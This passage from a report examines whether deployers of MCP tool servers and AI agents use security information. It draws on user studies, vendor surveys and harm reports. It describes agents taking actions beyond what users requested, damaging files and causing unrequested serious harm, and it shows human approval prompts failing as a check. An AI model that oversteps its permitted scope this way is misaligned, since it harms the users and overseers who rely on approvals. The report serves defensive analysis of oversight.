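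The closest substitute is a user study in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), in which 20 people chose servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock catalogue of 13, four of them malicious. Each entry had a detailed description, the source code and set-up instructions. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) chose at least one malicious server.

That sounds alarming, but the figure needs a baseline. The participants chose 3.15 servers on average. Somebody who picked three at random would include at least one malicious server with a probability of

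1 − (9/13 × 8/12 × 7/11) ≈ 0.71

or 71%. The participants were not choosing at random, because some servers suited the travel task better than others. Still, there is no sign that the available information steered them away from the malicious ones. One participant explained that he or she focused more on what the servers could do.

The researchers then told the participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to identify those four. One participant found all four, and eight found none. Participants found 1.15 on average, about the same as the 1.23 expected from naming four servers at random, although they may have named fewer than four.

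Security expertise seemed to help. The six participants who worked in security found 2.2 malicious servers on average, while the other 14 found 0.7. This is only weak evidence because the sample is so small, but it supports having somebody like Norvane's technician review a server, rather than the person who wants it.

The researchers wrote the malicious entries to look legitimate, so the study tested whether people can detect deception, not whether they use honest disclosures. An accurate statement that a weather server also reads stored credentials would have been much easier to act on.

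Simple labels may influence people more than details do. At least 14 of the 20 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances could increase their trust and make them less vigilant. If these self-reports are accurate, a badge such as the directory's outdated A grade for Quillmail can change a decision without anyone reading the evidence behind it.

People can also read a plain description of an action and approve the action anyway. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The agent took actions that went beyond the user's request, and its runtime prompts described each action without recommending approval. Participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

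In the same experiment, some participants could write standing rules in advance. These rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared while the agent was working.

This complicates the advice to settle permissions beforehand. A rule saves attention only if it allows or forbids something outright, as Norvane did by removing `send_message`. If the rule had been to ask before every message, someone would still have had to decide each time.

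Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that about 17% of users had enabled GitHub's read-only mode. This is the closest thing to a measurement of deployers' decisions outside the laboratory. Something led these users to give up functions to limit what their agents could do, but no evidence shows whether it was a disclosure, a company rule or a bad experience.

The other 83% did not necessarily ignore the risk. Many presumably want the agent to write code, and some may have limited it in another way, such as with a narrow access token. But Model Context Protocol also observes that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. If deployers do the same, what they learn after installing a server will rarely change what they allow it to do.

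### What organisations say about their own vetting

An organisation's first obstacle is that the person responsible for security may not know a server exists. According to Canale and Soulis, the vendor whose survey found unlisted MCP servers on developers' machines also reports that security teams see "roughly a third" of their organisation's AI use. Canale and Soulis also cite an IBM study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, only 37% of which had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use of it.

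Surveys of what organisations do with the servers they know about come mostly from vendors. The most relevant is *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) by Stacklok, which sells a platform for managing MCP servers. In December 2025, Stacklok surveyed 300 senior technical leaders in software, finance and retail, mostly in the United States and mostly at companies with over 2,500 employees.

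| Measure applied to MCP servers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Role-based permissions | 62% |
| Audit logging and monitoring | 55% |
| Zero-trust access control | 53% |
| Network isolation | 47% |

These figures probably overstate current practice. Some answers may describe intentions, because 59% of the respondents' organisations were still planning, evaluating or running a pilot. The 39% of respondents who had only a basic understanding of MCP servers and no hands-on experience may have been reporting what colleagues had told them.

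The survey also provides little evidence about disclosure. It had no questions about whether anybody checks who published a server, reads the tool descriptions, looks for advisories or has ever refused a server. A company could apply all four measures to a server without knowing anything about its publisher. Network isolation may well protect such a company, but it is not evidence that anyone used the information.

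Organisations also differed in which team managed security and compliance for MCP. It was the security team at 38% of them, the AI or data team at 28%, and the engineering team at 20%. An advisory sent to the security team may therefore have to reach another department before anyone can switch off the affected server.

Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, cover AI agents in general. One of them, commissioned by the security company Token Security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to The Paypers. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that when an agent exceeds its permitted scope, 38% of respondents said they require human approval for the action, 24% said they require it to be logged, and only 11% said they block it automatically. The most common response therefore relies on a person to read a prompt, which Anthropic's testers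 did badly.

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in the other survey, carried out with the identity-software company Strata, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system. The sponsors of both surveys benefit if readers conclude that agents are out of control. Admissions of weakness may still be more believable than claims of good practice, because respondents have less reason to invent them.

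Netskope, which sells network and data security, reports that 39% of organisations in its survey had experienced a near-miss in which AI could have exposed data, and that 17% of those changed nothing afterwards. Presumably the other 83% changed something, so a near-miss seems to be a strong prompt to act. But the survey covers AI of every kind, and a near-miss is far more vivid than a line in a publisher's documentation, so the figure is weak evidence of how deployers respond to disclosures.

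There seems to be no independent research on whether deployers act on the information. No published interview study appears to have followed an organisation as it vetted a third-party tool server and recorded what its staff read and which facts led them to refuse or restrict the server.

### Evidence about harm

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action (a few reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

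In these reports, missing or uninformative approval preceded real damage. We can't estimate from them how much damage better approval prompts would prevent, because the collection contains only cases that went wrong. Many other users may have turned on automatic approval and never lost a file.

Only Anthropic has compared harm between groups. Between May and June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the severity of what happened. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

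Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the risks of their work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Above all, the comparison is between a person and an automated reviewer, so it doesn't show whether deployers who know more about their tools suffer less harm. No other study seems to have measured that either.

A small firm can test the earlier stages on itself. At Norvane, an employee reads each reply the agent drafts before copying it into the main mailbox, and after several hundred harmless drafts she may stop reading them closely. With the staff's agreement, the technician could occasionally insert drafts with the wrong bank details, stop them from being sent, and count how many the employees catch. If they miss most of them, Norvane should stop relying on the check and have the agent leave payment details out of its drafts.
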